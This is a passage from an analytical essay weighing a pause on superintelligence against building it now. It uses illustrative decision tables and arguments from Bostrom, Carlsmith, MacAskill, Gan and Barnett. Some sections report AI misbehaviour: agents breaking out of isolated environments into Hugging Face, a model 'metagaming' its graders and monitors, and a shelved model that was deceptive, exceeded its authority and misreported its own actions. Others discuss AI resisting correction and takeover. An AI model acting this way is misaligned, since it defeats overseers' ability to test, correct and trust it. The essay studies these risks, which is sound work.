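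### Copies and knowledge that nobody can recall

Even if people shut down a dangerous superintelligence, someone may still have a copy, and many engineers may remember how they built it. The risk that someone restarts or rebuilds it would be permanent if at least one copy or description of the method survived where the authorities could not find it. But running a copy takes a large number of chips, so governments that controlled the chips could tolerate a few missing copies.

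Finnveden and colleagues recount that Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns during its long isolation, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The rest of the world had kept guns and the knowledge of how to make them.

Shutting down a superintelligence would not quite restore the world that existed before the launch, because everybody would know that one could be built, and a second project would have less to discover. But governments that had just survived a disaster would probably be much more willing to enforce a ban.

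### Superintelligence as a way to keep options open

A successful launch might give people more choices than they have now. For example, the superintelligence might be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it, change its goals or switch it off. Its makers could then replace any instructions they had got wrong. A superintelligence might also reduce the risk of war and disease, make everyone richer, and help people work out what they want before they commit to it.

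MacAskill develops this idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He distrusts detailed plans for an ideal society because past utopias often look terrible to later generations. He would rather aim for an intermediate state from which society could find its way to a very good future, much as adventurers lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around even if they don't know where they should end up. The conditions he suggests for this state include very little risk of catastrophe and a wide range of futures still open.

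MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, an international satellite network, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these came into force four years later. In a society where AI did most of the thinking, a great deal could change in one year, so laws and institutions might expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years.

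Supporters of building can use this to argue from option value for their own side. If people could choose more freely after a successful launch, a permanent ban would deprive them of that freedom as well as of cures and wealth. That freedom makes success more valuable, but it is a weak reason to hurry, because a later success would bring most of it too. Suppose success is worth 120 instead of 100 because it keeps more futures open. The sturdy pause, which has a 5% chance of becoming permanent and a 5% chance of ending in reckless building, still beats building now, by 2.05 instead of 2.75. Success would have to be worth more than about 179 for building now to be the better choice.

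MacAskill lists slowing the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, among the ways to keep options open, so he is not arguing for faster development either.

Keeping options open can require a great deal of power. MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people may have to make some institutions permanent to stop someone from locking in much worse ones. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to protect everyone's freedom to reflect could itself impose permanent values. Critics of a long pause make much the same complaint about the power needed to enforce it.

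### Why correction depends on safety

Developers would have to make a superintelligence corrigible (open to correction by people) before they launched it. If they failed, they could not fix the mistake afterwards, because fixing it would require the system to accept correction. A system that would resist being changed might also behave well until people could no longer stop it. Tests on weaker systems would help only if the results carried over to much more capable ones, which Scher and colleagues doubt.

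Developers could also try to make a takeover unattractive to AI systems. In a 2026 conversation with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, MacAskill proposed training AI systems to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work and creating institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. A cautious AI with a decent income would have less reason to gamble on seizing power. But developers would still have to know how to train that caution, so the proposal changes the safety problem without avoiding it.

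Making an AI perfectly corrigible doesn't settle who may correct it. If an AI obeyed a dictator's every correction, the dictator could control it easily, but anyone else would find it very hard to control. An AI with good values might refuse to help with a coup, but it might also refuse a correction that people had good reason to make. MacAskill accepts that giving an AI good values and making it corrigible involve real trade-offs. Developers who make a launch easier to undo may therefore also make it easier for a small group to rule permanently, unless several institutions share control.

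### If a failed launch can be undone

The numerical example has so far treated every failed launch as final. Let s be the chance that people can undo a failure and return to a future without superintelligence, worth 30. A failure is then worth 30s on average instead of 0. At even odds of success, building now is worth

½ × 100 + ½ × 30s = 50 + 15s

Waiting also becomes more valuable, because a pause can end in a launch that fails. Reckless building, which has a 30% chance of success, is now worth 30 + 21s. Building at the end of the pause without having learned anything is worth 50 + 15s. An informed choice is still worth 65, since someone who knows that a launch would fail does not attempt it. For the sturdy pause, with an even chance of learning the truth and a loss of 2 from delay, the value is

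0.05 × 30 + 0.05 × (30 + 21s) + 0.9 × [½ × 65 + ½ × (50 + 15s)] − 2 = 52.75 + 7.8s

| Chance of undoing a failed launch, s | Build now | Sturdy pause | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 52.75 | Wait |
| 20% | 53 | 54.3 | Wait |
| 38% | 55.7 | 55.7 | About equal |
| 60% | 59 | 57.4 | Build now |
| 100% | 65 | 60.6 | Build now |

Building first is better once s exceeds about 38%. If people could always undo a failure, building now would be worth 65, as much as knowing the truth in advance, because they could find out whether superintelligence worked by trying it. These figures are illustrative.

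A 38% chance of undoing a failure may be harder to reach than it sounds. If half of failed launches killed everyone, people would have to recover from about 76% of the others. The required chance would also be 76% if nobody died but the damaged world they returned to was worth 15 instead of 30. If both were true, building first could not be the better choice, even if people recovered from every failure they survived.

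The risk of rule by a small group also raises the threshold, because a launch can go well technically and still end badly. If a quarter of the launches counted as successes led to a lasting dictatorship worth 20, success would be worth 80 on average, and building first would be better only if s were above about 48%. This assumes that a pause would not change the chance of a dictatorship. Pausing would be a better option if it gave governments time to share control over AI, and a worse one if it concentrated power in the hands of its enforcers.

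The value of s is also closely tied to the safety problem. If developers gave a superintelligence the wrong goals but managed to make it accept correction, people could undo the failure. Someone who expects developers to fail at both tasks together should set s close to zero.

### Which is harder to undo

A ban on superintelligence should usually be easier to undo than a failed launch. Someone who wants to end a ban faces human opponents, who grow old, change their minds and disagree with one another, and the forces in the table of past regimes would still operate. Those forces may no longer operate against the rule of a superintelligence, or of a group that controls one.

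The difference is smaller if a ban allows other advanced AI. *AGI and Lock-in* relies on AI of roughly human ability, and Finnveden and colleagues think systems well below human ability in some areas might be enough. Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would preserve access to current AI applications. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) report in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that governments already use AI for video surveillance and that researchers are testing it as a lie detector. They add that a regime could secure permanent loyalty far more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. Officials enforcing a ban would have an obvious reason to use such tools.

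A permanent ban might even be one of the easier things to lock in. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up technological progress altogether. They also describe a regime that depends on weaker but more reliable AI and has to stop anyone from building something better. Such a regime would in effect enforce a permanent ban on superintelligence. If a ban also covered AI of human ability, its enforcers would lack the best tools for making it permanent, but people would lose more of AI's benefits.

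The comparison also depends on how bad each mistake would be. In the numerical example, a launch that fails for good scores 30 less than a future without superintelligence, and a permanent ban scores 70 less than a successful launch. Suppose that waiting does no harm and always reveals whether a launch would succeed, and that a prohibition has a chance q of never being lifted. If s is the share of failed launches that people could undo, building now scores on average 15 × (1 − s) less than a fully informed choice, and the prohibition scores 35q less. The prohibition is then better if q is below about 43% when no failure can be undone, or below 34% when a fifth can. For someone who scores an irreversible catastrophe at −20 instead of 0, the limit is 71% when no failure can be undone. These limits are far above the 15% found for the sturdy pause, because that calculation also includes the losses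 from delay, the risk of reckless building and an even chance of learning nothing.

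## What waiting would teach and what it would risk

The formula for a pause that can fail includes only one benefit of waiting, the chance to learn whether superintelligence would succeed. Safety research during a pause could also make superintelligence less dangerous. Arguments for a pause often treat these two benefits as one, although they depend on different things and can support different policies.

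### Learning about the danger and reducing it

Quasi-option value counts only one benefit of postponing superintelligence, which is that people may learn it is too dangerous in time to decide against building it. It does not include the benefit of research that reduces the danger, because people then still build superintelligence, with a better chance that the launch succeeds.

A pause could be worthwhile for the second reason alone. Take the sturdy pause, which has a 5% chance of becoming permanent and a 5% chance of ending in reckless building, and suppose that nobody learns whether a launch would succeed. If the chance of success stays at 50%, the pause is worth 46, less than the 50 from building at once. If research raises the chance to 60%, the pause is worth

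0.05 × 30 + 0.05 × 30 + 0.9 × 60 − 2 = 55

It breaks even when the chance of success reaches about 54%. These figures are illustrative, as before.

Waiting could let people learn how dangerous superintelligence is and develop safer methods of building it. Each benefit makes the other less important, since safer methods leave fewer catastrophes for people to avoid by learning about the danger. A government that would build superintelligence regardless of the evidence would gain nothing from learning, but would still gain from safer methods.

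### Carlsmith's break-even

Carlsmith weighs the safety gained by delaying superintelligence against the risks people run in the meantime. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Carlsmith puts civilisation's risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year, rounding up an estimate by Toby Ord. If a safe superintelligence would remove both risks entirely, another year of delay would have to cut the risk from superintelligence by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks research could easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

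The next table uses the two background risks as thresholds. The risk from superintelligence starts at 50%, and research reduces it by a fixed proportion each year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Reduction in the first year | Years until the reduction drops below 0.75 points | Years until it drops below 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | About 18 | About 37 |
| 5% | 2.5 points | About 23 | About 63 |
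| 1% | 0.5 points | None | About 160 |

If research is fairly fast, both thresholds allow a long pause. If it is slow, someone concerned with people now alive should not wait at all, while someone concerned only with civilisation's survival should wait more than a century.

The thresholds are slightly too demanding. A person who dies during the wait loses a long future only if the launch would have succeeded, so at a 50% risk the threshold for individuals is closer to 0.4 points than to 0.75.

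Carlsmith also thinks the 2.5% yearly death rate in Bostrom's timing formula is much too high. At 0.75%, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from 9.4 years to about 20. The lower rate is right for the next few years, because much of the world's population is young. But over several decades the people now alive will age and die at a higher rate, so 20 years is probably too long.

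### When a month of delay is worth most

A month of delay may be worth more at some stages of development than at others. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides a growing supply of computing power among its customers, safety research, and research that makes its AI more capable. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*.

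Some of the danger comes from running a system of a given capability, and it builds up for as long as the system is in use. The rest comes from moving to a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet. A pause stops the second kind but not the first. Safety research reduces both in the same proportion, and what researchers learn now goes on protecting later systems. The value of pausing for a month is therefore

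m × A − w

Here A is all the danger still ahead, m is the proportion by which a month of research reduces it, and w is the danger of running the existing system for another month. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up over time. A total of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a probability of 75% corresponds to H = 1.386. At the start, m is 0.086 and w is 0.002. A month's pause then removes about 50 times as much danger as it adds.

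As time passes, less danger lies ahead and the existing system becomes more dangerous to run. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest. From about month 16, pausing with the usual amount of safety research makes a catastrophe more likely.

If the company pauses for a year at the start and moves its capability researchers' chips to safety research, the risk falls from 75% to 15%. Bostrom prefers to pause late because he expects safety research to go faster once developers have more advanced systems. Gan finds that the earliest start is still best even if research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. A later start helps noticeably only if half of what researchers learn early on also does not apply to the final systems. The best time to pause is then about nine months in, which leaves a risk of 27%, compared with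 30% for pausing at the start. In this scenario, pausing too late raises the risk far more than pausing too early. But even the earliest pause in the model comes after AI has taken over software engineering, so the result does not settle whether to stop today, as Scher and colleagues propose.

The paper's title refers to two promises a regulator might want to make: that the monthly danger will never exceed a ceiling, and that no advance will arrive more than a year late, in case a rival overtakes. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to cut the danger of running the final system by a factor of about 57. That takes at least 17 months even if all the company's chips go to safety, and the deadline allows 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule. If it is at least 69% as productive, the company can meet both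 by doing only safety research for a year and then following its original development path, with all its spare chips on safety. At 69%, this plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. In the model, this is the most useful thing to learn, because it determines how long a pause has to last. If the research achieves nothing, slowing down can do harm. For example, one rule that limits the chips for capability research raises the risk by about 5 points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous system.

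Gan assumes that the company obeys the rules and that the danger ends once the final system exists. The 75% risk is also far above the median answers in surveys of AI researchers, which Gan gives as 5% to 10%. A lower risk makes each month of delay worth less, but at 10%, if research were as productive as Gan assumes, a month's pause at the start would still remove about 0.8 percentage points of risk. A whole year's delay would have to achieve about the same reduction to meet Carlsmith's threshold for individuals.

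### Learning without the most capable systems

If lessons from weaker systems do not carry over to stronger ones, a ban on training stronger systems would prevent people from learning what they most need to know. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives this worry some support. It treats rigorous safety cases as a goal and says they are hard to achieve because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

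OpenAI has learned some things only when its systems misbehaved. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer while it set stricter security standards. It restarted one of the larger runs on 28 August. Research on weaker models might not have exposed the problem. But people can learn from a break-in only if they remain in control afterwards, and with a superintelligence they might not.

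More capable systems can also be harder to test. In a safety document about its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) discusses "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. Sometimes the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI measures metagaming only when it appears in the model's written reasoning, so it may miss some cases.

The numerical example shows how much this can matter. If a safe system passes a test 90% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time, then at even odds of success, using the test to decide is worth 60, compared with 50 for building without it and 65 for certain knowledge. If dangerous systems pass 60% of the time instead, using the test is worth only 52.5. Above about 77%, the test is worthless because a failed test is no longer strong enough evidence to make refraining the better choice, even though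 safe systems still pass more often.

Researchers can learn some things without stronger systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations work inside the company to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Such work could continue during a pause. If AI systems did much of the safety research, as Carlsmith hopes, the rules of the pause would have to leave researchers enough chips and access to fairly capable models.

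### A release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model was highly deceptive and willing to go beyond what users had asked for. According to Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*), it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authority and one of reporting its own actions.

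This is a small example of quasi-option value. OpenAI tested the model before committing, and the results changed its decision despite commercial reasons to go ahead. Supporters of a pause can say that evidence about safety is obtainable and that developers sometimes act on it. Supporters of building can reply that OpenAI got the evidence by training the model, which a pause might have forbidden. The wait was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

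Testing a system before release does not protect against its escape during training. The case also shows that waiting for the next model does not guarantee a safer one.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praises the decision but objects to a private company making it. The objection also matters for option value, because a test result is useful only if whoever receives it will act on it. Another company might not have done the same, and OpenAI might not do so again when more is at stake.

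### Rivals and secret projects

A country that pauses alone may not keep its lead for long. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A single company has even less reason to expect others to wait. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that Anthropic withdrew an earlier pledge to pause, arguing that the world becomes less safe if one developer stops while its rivals race. This is a good objection to pausing alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that also binds the rivals.

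Such an agreement would need inspections that work. Carlsmith points to the convention banning biological weapons, which had no effective means of verification. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for many years despite the ban. AI might also speed up a secret project. If it doubled the pace of algorithmic progress Carlsmith cites, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in just over one year instead of two.

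Carlsmith also worries that democracies could lose their lead over authoritarian countries during a pause, and that those countries might then use AI to gain lasting military and economic dominance. A pause that kept every country at its current level of AI development would avoid this, but Carlsmith doubts that real agreements would work this way.

### Chips that pile up

In Gan's scenario, the supply of computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that had paused could then advance much faster than before. The AI Futures Project warns that chips left unused under an international agreement could cause a very rapid takeoff when the agreement ended. Writers call such a build-up of computing power an overhang.

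In Gan's model, however, the extra speed is an advantage. A year's pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 points even if researchers learn nothing, because the company then spends less time with each dangerous system. This result depends on the assumption that moving quickly to a more capable system is no more dangerous than moving slowly. Gan accepts that if haste made each step riskier, the faster progress after a pause could add to the danger.

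The extra chips could also go to safety research. After a year's pause, the company needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to repeat its original development path. The danger of an overhang therefore depends largely on whether governments can still control how companies use their chips once the pause ends.

### A more dangerous world

Carlsmith expects the risk of a biological catastrophe to rise as AI makes the necessary skills available to more people, and notes that this is an argument for pausing early if the world pauses at all. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's models were already close enough to its highest danger threshold for biology by June 2026 that the company tightened its controls. Even an immediate pause would leave those models in use.

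Suppose that the yearly risk to civilisation rose tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. If research cut a 50% risk from superintelligence by 10% a year, the justified wait would fall from 37 years to about 15. If research cut it by only 1% a year, the justified wait would fall from 160 years to nothing. A dangerous world is therefore a strong reason against a pause mainly for people who expect safety research to be slow. AI short of superintelligence might improve defences against disease, which would make waiting safer.

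Carlsmith warns that governments might have to enforce an agreement with cyberattacks or military strikes on forbidden projects, and that these could lead to a war between great powers.

### How soon the chance to wait may lapse

The AI Futures Project published its latest forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They put the chance of reaching the end point of Gan's model, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks, before 2028 at 35% to 65%. On these forecasts, a government that spent all of 2027 deciding whether to pause would have roughly even odds of deciding too late.

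Their main evidence is a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the details in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimated that from October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's internal models rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about test difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence.

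These forecasts have moved a good deal, and the next revision could go in either direction. The AI Futures Project's earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. As recently as August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer from METR's study.

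Other forecasters also disagree. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause, but many people remain sceptical.

If the short forecasts are right, governments have little time to design a pause, and a hasty agreement is more likely to break down or to lack a good way to end. Yet waiting to design a better one could mean starting too late. Lifland and colleagues add that if a company trains an AI that can replace its researchers in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the method and may be able to steal the model too. A pause that began after such a theft would have to stop a rival that already had the technology. These risks strengthen Carlsmith's case for building the capacity to pause now, even for someone who doubts the forecasts.

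### What would change the value of waiting

Several kinds of evidence would make a pause more or less attractive:

| Observation | Effect on the value of waiting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods that work on one generation of models also work on the next | Raises it | Research on existing systems makes later ones safer |
| Models recognise tests more often | Lowers it | Test results are less likely to justify a change of decision |
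| Inspectors reliably find hidden data centres in trials | Raises it | A secret project is less likely to finish first |
| A large secret AI project goes undetected for years | Lowers it | The pause may only change who builds superintelligence |
| AI improves defences against pandemics | Raises it | Fewer people die during the wait |
| AI makes biological attacks more common | Lowers it, especially for a long pause | The background risk rises |

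If each new model were more deceptive than the last despite years of safety research, building would look more dangerous, but so would relying on research to fix the problem. That pattern might lead someone who supports a pause to support a permanent ban instead. A long run of good test results would favour ending a pause only if evaluators could also show that the models had not learned to recognise the tests.

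## People alive now and future generations

A pause keeps a choice open only for people who live through it. If governments waited 20 years and then built a superintelligence that cured ageing, the cure would come too late for everyone who had died in the meantime, although civilisation would almost certainly have survived. People who hold a person-affecting view, judging a choice by its effects on people who already exist, therefore value waiting differently from longtermists, who give most weight to the very long-run future.

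The next table uses the 2.5% yearly death rate from Bostrom's models and the 0.1% yearly risk to civilisation that Carlsmith uses.

| Length of pause | People alive now who live to see it end | Chance that civilisation survives it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 88% | 99.5% |
| 20 years | 61% | 98% |
| 50 years | 29% | 95% |
| 100 years | 8% | 90% |

Because the real death rate starts lower and rises with age, more than 61% of people now alive will probably survive 20 years, and far fewer than 8% will survive a century.

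Suppose that a pause never fails and always ends with people knowing whether superintelligence would succeed. Anyone who misses the launch gets the future they would have had anyway, worth 30 in the numerical example. If a is the share who are still there at the end, the pause is worth

30 + 35a

where 35 is the gap between choosing with full knowledge and never building. For people alive now, a century's pause is worth 32.9, hardly more than the 30 from a permanent ban. For civilisation it is worth 61.7. The pause beats building at once, worth 50, as long as a is above 57%. That allows about 22 years for people alive now and about 560 for civilisation. As before, the figures are only illustrative.

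The option to launch superintelligence remains after the people who first hold it die. About 130 million babies are born each year, so by the end of a 20-year pause, more than two billion people who do not exist today could benefit from a launch. Someone who holds a person-affecting view today would give those people's benefits no weight, but someone who holds the same view in 20 years would count them in full.

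### Astronomical waste

The best-known argument for patience, in Bostrom's *Astronomical waste* (2003), starts with an apparent case for haste. Advanced technology could support an enormous population of happy people across the reachable universe, so every delay in settling it means fewer lives. On his most conservative estimate, each second of delay loses 100 trillion potential lives. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, might conclude that technology should advance as fast as possible.

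Bostrom concludes that safety should take priority over speed, where safety means the probability that people ever settle the universe. Suppose the future could last a billion years. Starting it 10 million years late would lose 1% of it, and raising the chance that it happens by one percentage point would gain at least as much. A total utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

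This calculation leaves out the dangers of waiting, which limit how long a longtermist would delay far more than the lost time does. At a risk of 0.1% a year, civilisation has practically no chance of lasting 10 million years. If waiting would raise the chance of a successful launch from 50% to 51%, the gain would justify a delay of only about 20 years at that risk. If people could remove every danger except natural ones, which Ord puts at 1 in 10,000 per century, the same gain would justify about 20,000 years.

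The argument also assumes that civilisation would be very safe once it had superintelligence. If the 0.1% yearly risk continued for ever, civilisation would last another thousand years on average instead of a billion, and much less would be at stake in the launch.

### A delay and a loss

If people cannot settle the universe without superintelligence, a pause that becomes permanent would prevent them from doing so, just as extinction would. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, compares extinction with a future in which humanity, out of fear, never builds advanced AI. In that future, people live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as they do now, until a supervolcano or an asteroid kills them. The essay supposes that this would realise a billionth of humanity's potential, which would make it nearly as great a loss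 as extinction.

The billionth is an invented figure, and the essay gives reasons to think that space settlement needs advanced AI but cannot show that it does. Given 100,000 years, human scientists might achieve a good deal without advanced AI. In that case, a ban would postpone the great future instead of destroying it, and on Bostrom's reasoning the delay would matter little.

For someone who accepts the premise, even a small risk that a pause becomes permanent can outweigh a gain in safety. If a future without superintelligence is worth almost nothing, a pause that raises the chance of success from 50% to 51% is worthwhile only if the chance that it never ends is below about 2%. The same person could accept a delay of 10 million years for that one-percentage-point gain if civilisation were sure to survive the delay. If research raised the chance of success to 75%, they could accept up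 to a one in three chance that the pause never ends.

A low score for a future without superintelligence also removes most of the quasi-option value. If that future is worth nothing, people who learn that superintelligence would fail gain nothing by not building it, so choosing with full knowledge is worth 50, the same as building at once. Longtermists who give that future such a low score have a reason to pause only if pausing makes an eventual launch more likely to succeed. Learning that one design is dangerous would still help them, because they could try another.

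Someone who cares only about people alive now has the opposite priorities. If a pause lasts a century, it makes little difference to them whether it ever ends, because nearly everyone alive today will be dead by then. They care mainly about whether the pause lasts five years or 40.

### Barnett's objections

Barnett denies that an AI takeover would be an astronomical loss. A large enough asteroid could leave the Earth with no intelligent life and little prospect of any, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably carry on, build their own civilisation and perhaps spread through space. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but he thinks one should weigh it against what AI could do for them. He adds that any AI capable of killing everyone could also transform medicine.

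How much this matters depends on what the AI civilisation would be like. A longtermist who scored it at 40, higher than a future without superintelligence, would want to build regardless of what they learned, so learning would be worth nothing to them. If the AI systems had no conscious experience, or if their civilisation contained vast suffering, the argument from astronomical waste would apply again. Barnett sees no good reason to think that only biological brains can produce minds that matter morally. One reader of his post replied that AI systems might still use the universe's resources in ways that were worth little by the reader's own values. Barnett's objection establishes that human extinction need not be an astronomical loss, but he offers little evidence that the AI civilisation would be good.

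He also doubts that anyone can predict effects over billions of years. Experts on housing policy have plenty of data, yet disagree about its effects over 20 or 30 years. He would want proof that a delay changes the far future permanently, rather than just postponing a world run by AI. The same reader replied that some broad predictions are easier than detailed ones. An observer five million years ago who knew humans were coming could not have foreseen much about chimpanzees' future, but might have guessed that humans would dominate them. This reply is reasonable for extinction, whose effects plainly last. Supporters of a pause still have to show that it would prevent extinction, but that only requires predicting decades ahead.

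In 2023, Barnett questioned four assumptions behind Bostrom's argument: that settling twice as many galaxies is twice as good, that nothing is lost if other people replace those now alive, that a civilisation delayed by a million years would be just as valuable, and that future well-being should not be discounted.

The argument does not require humanity to settle space. If humanity stayed on Earth for another million years, with 10 billion people alive at a time and each living for a century, 100 trillion people would live, or more than 12,000 for every person alive today. But the argument does require giving future lives the same weight as present ones. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the entire future, however long, counts for no more than 100 years at today's value. Most philosophers who write about future generations reject such discounting because it treats a person's suffering as less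 important merely for happening later.

His objection to the third assumption is the most awkward for supporters of very long pauses. He asks why we should worry so much about giving AI the right values if civilisation would be just as valuable after a million years of cultural and biological change. And if human values are fragile, a long wait could corrupt them too. The objection is a good reason not to wait for millennia, but values are unlikely to drift as far in 20 years.

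### Weight on both views

Most people care about those around them and about what comes later. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom suggests that concern for children and concern for parents may roughly cancel out. He thinks giving priority to the worst off would shift this balance slightly towards a later launch. This is because old people have less time left, so their interests would count for more, and the people they care about are mostly younger.

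Häggström objects that this covers only affection among people who are alive. He cares about future generations, and Bostrom's analysis leaves that preference out even though Häggström is an existing person. Concern for the unborn gives no obvious reason to launch early, unlike concern for living people, who may have elderly parents to save.

Even moderate concern for civilisation's survival would affect the choice between building at once and the pause described at the start of this section. The last column gives the weight a person would have to put on that survival, with the rest on people alive now, to prefer the pause.

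| Length of pause | Value for people alive now | Value for civilisation | Weight on civilisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 51.2 | 64.3 | None |
| 30 years | 46.5 | 64.0 | 20% |
| 50 years | 40.0 | 63.3 | 43% |
| 100 years | 32.9 | 61.7 | 59% |

The weight can represent how much an existing person cares about descendants, or how much credence a decision maker gives to longtermism. Someone who gives a fifth of the weight to civilisation would accept a delay of 30 years instead of 22. Only someone who cares more about civilisation than about everyone now alive would accept a century.

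These results depend on scoring both views on the same scale from 0 to 100. Adding up lives instead would give a very different answer. Barnett's post gives 10²³ as a low estimate of the future lives in Bostrom's argument. Even at a weight of 1%, those lives would count more than 100 billion times as much as the people alive today. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that some mixed views lead to much the same conclusion as total utilitarianism. Barnett rejects any theory that makes living people count for almost nothing. A common scale avoids that result by limiting how much the size of the future can matter, but a total utilitarian would dispute that limit.

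### If people lived longer

A medical advance would bring the two views closer by letting more people survive the wait. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. He says it might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because waiting that long would carry the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now.

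If this advance cut the death rate by 90% after five years, 79% of people now alive would survive a 50-year pause, compared with 29% in the first table. The longest pause that is better than building at once would rise from 22 years to about 180. People would have a reason to wait longer as soon as they could see the advance coming, because they could then expect to live for more years.

Bostrom does not expect such an advance soon, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. He thinks it more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away. Barnett doubts that specialised medical AI could cure ageing. He points out that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also depended on other industries, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. He thinks general-purpose AI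 could speed up the whole economy, but that what makes it useful also makes it dangerous.

If he is right, a pause that allowed medical AI and forbade the rest could not spare people alive now most of the harm of pausing. But even a medical gain much smaller than a cure for ageing would justify a longer pause. If the death rate halved after five years, the longest worthwhile pause would rise from 22 years to about 40.

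### Where the two views part

On both views, a short pause is worthwhile if it greatly improves safety. If two years of research raised the chance of success from 50% to 60%, the pause would be worth 58.5 for people alive now and 59.9 for civilisation, even if nobody learned whether the launch would succeed. Barnett himself would accept a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably hold AI back a good deal, despite the costs to people alive today and to civilisation's security. On both views, a pause is not worthwhile if nobody learns anything from it and it doesn't make superintelligence safer.

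Barnett would refuse to wait a decade for a single percentage point. He says nearly a billion people would die in that time, though at the present rate of 60 million a year the figure is closer to 600 million. On a person-affecting view he is clearly right. If the chance of success without a delay is 50%, waiting would reduce the chance that a person now alive sees a successful launch from 50% to about 40% at an annual death rate of 2.5%, or to about 47% at the present rate. Civilisation's chance of success would rise from 50% to 50.5%, so a longtermist should narrowly accept the delay.

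The disagreement is larger when research is slow. Bostrom had planned to analyse the timing of superintelligence from the longtermist side as well, but set this aside for later work that he says "might never get done". His formula for the best delay can be adapted by replacing the yearly death rate with the 0.1% risk to civilisation. Starting from a 50% risk, it gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay for people alive now | Best delay for civilisation |
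|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 years | 8 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 1% | None | 170 years |

In the middle row, the risk has fallen to 19% by the date that is best for people alive now. If the launch happens then, each person still living has an 81% chance of benefiting. If it happens at the later date, about half of them die first, and each one's chance of seeing a successful launch falls to 49%. But civilisation's chance of a successful launch rises from 81% to 96%. Better evidence about AI would not settle this dispute, because the two sides could agree on every figure and still want launches almost 30 years apart.
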